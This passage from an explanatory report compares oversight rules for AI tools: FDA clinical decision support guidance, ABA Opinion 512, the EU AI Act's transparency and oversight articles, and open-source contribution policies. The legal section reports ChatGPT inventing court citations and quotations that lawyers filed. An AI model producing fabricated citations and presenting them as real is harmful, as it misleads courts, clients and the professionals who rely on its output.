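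Standards bodies are working on AI-specific guidance. ELISA's slides list a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until it is published, caution about the tools seems justified. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a study of language models in safety-critical engineering, predicts large efficiency gains but warns that the models' output may not meet the field's quality requirements.

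### Independent review of medical recommendations

In the United States, a program that recommends a treatment may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals. To qualify, a program must work with medical information, but not analyse medical images or signals, and it must support a professional's decision. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, and the maker must not intend the professional to rely primarily on the program.

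If a program recommends halving an antibiotic dose and shows the patient's kidney test and the guideline that sets the lower dose, a doctor can check whether the advice follows from them. She can't do this if the program displays only "high risk: reduce dose". The test of whether a doctor can check the advice is close to Fok and Weld's idea of an explanation that allows verification, since it concerns the reasons for the advice rather than the calculation inside the program.

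According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers of medical software state its purpose, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor considering the software for a child could learn from this, for example, that the makers tested it only on adults, but she would not learn why it gave a particular answer.

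The FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in early January and replaced that version three weeks later, on January 29. Programs previously had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. Hooper Lundy explains that the FDA will no longer enforce its device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

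The FDA also now holds that a professional may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation if she has to act at once, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). This is sensible, since a doctor with one minute to decide can't use an explanation that takes three minutes to read. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, the National Law Review reports. But Covington notes that the FDA hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical, and that the guidance doesn't address AI.

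A program that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device, and the maker may have to submit evidence about its safety and performance (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Much as in aviation, either the user can check each output or somebody has to vouch for the tool, the way researchers use trials to vouch for medicines that nobody can fully explain.

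The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do. A doctor may never open the sources a program displays, just as most of Theta's users never opened the ones they were shown.

### What lawyers have to understand and check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is unusual in calling for both knowledge of the tool and a check of its output. The opinion interprets the association's model rules of conduct, on which most states base their own, so it is influential but not binding.

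The duty of competence requires a lawyer to have a "reasonable understanding" of what the particular tool can and cannot do. She doesn't have to be an expert and can draw on the knowledge of others. She must also verify the output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has an AI summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 100 randomly chosen summaries would suggest an error rate below about 3 percent. That may be acceptable for a first look at the contracts, but not for citations in a court brief, which she can check one by one.

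*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) illustrates both duties. A New York lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine, and he had asked it whether the cases were real. Knowing how language models produce text would have given him a reason to be suspicious, but looking up the cases would have been enough, even if he knew nothing about language models. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

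Later penalties have been heavier. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers and removed three from the case. Two of them had not used ChatGPT, but their names were on the filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and other AI tools to check the result for errors, but had not read it before filing. The court said the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, wherever it came from.

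The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It passed 1,000 cases during 2026. Many involve people without a lawyer, and not every case ended in a penalty. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and it can't be used to work out how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

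### Transparency and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or decide who gets credit. Writing code does not by itself make a coding assistant high-risk. Three of the Act's articles concern what people need to understand.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, when it may create risks and how people should oversee it. Where applicable, they must also include information that helps explain the system's output. A provider could meet much of this with test results, without tracing what the model computes.

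Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse what it recommends. The article lets them check outputs but generally does not require them to check every one. Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, is an exception: two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from that rule.

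Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A man refused a loan could learn that a credit score was decisive and that his short employment history counted against him, but not necessarily how the model had weighed that history.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for all three articles. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 14 are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to keep its original date, but it relies on the definition of high-risk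 systems, which is in the postponed part, so it is uncertain how much anyone can get from it before December 2027. Once the requirements apply, providers who breach Articles 13 or 14 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Contribution policies of open-source projects

Open-source projects can refuse code, though they can't fine anyone. LLVM, the set of compiler tools that Trail of Bits extended, adopted a policy in early 2026 that lets contributors use any tool as long as there is a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote before they ask anyone else to, and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM also bars agents that submit work without a person's approval. Contributors may not use AI on the simple tasks LLVM reserves for beginners, because those tasks are meant to teach people.

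The Linux kernel's guidelines likewise make whoever submits a change responsible for reviewing all the generated code in it. Only a person may add the "signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code. Submitters should also name the AI tool they used. A maintainer may ask for a fuller explanation to check that the submitter understands how the code works, and may reject the change outright.

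Both projects therefore expect submitters to understand the code but don't ask them to understand the model. This expectation matches the concern about ownership among the reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed. A contributor who can answer questions about a change has probably read it, and maintainers can check whether she can answer them far more easily than they can find out how she tested the change.

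The QEMU project, whose software lets one kind of computer imitate another, went further in 2025 by deciding to decline any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. Contributors must certify that they may submit their code under the project's licence, and QEMU's maintainers did not think anyone could confidently certify this for a model's output. Testing the code or understanding it better would not remove that legal objection.

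Aviary, a smaller project that develops software for designing aircraft, accepts generated code if contributors disclose it, but recommends using AI only for small, limited tasks. Its maintainers give this advice because they have seen current models produce large, fragmented code. They may change the advice as models improve.

| Setting | Knowledge of the tool | Check of the output | If nobody makes the check |
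| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation software | None if the company verifies the output | Required, unless the company qualifies the tool | The company must qualify the tool, with detailed evidence of how its makers built it if it writes the most critical code |
| Car software | None if detection is very likely | Counts according to how likely it is to catch errors | The team must qualify the tool if it could affect safety |
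| US medical advice software | Plain-language account of development and validation | The professional must be able to make one | If the design does not allow a check, the FDA regulates the software as a device |
| US lawyers | Reasonable understanding of capabilities and limits | Required, to a degree that depends on the task | Possible fines, removal from the case or professional discipline |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Enough to interpret the output and oversee the system | People must be able to override it; two must confirm most biometric matches | Possible fines for providers whose design prevents oversight |
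| LLVM and the Linux kernel | None, though Linux submitters should name the tool | The submitter must review the code | Maintainers can reject the change |
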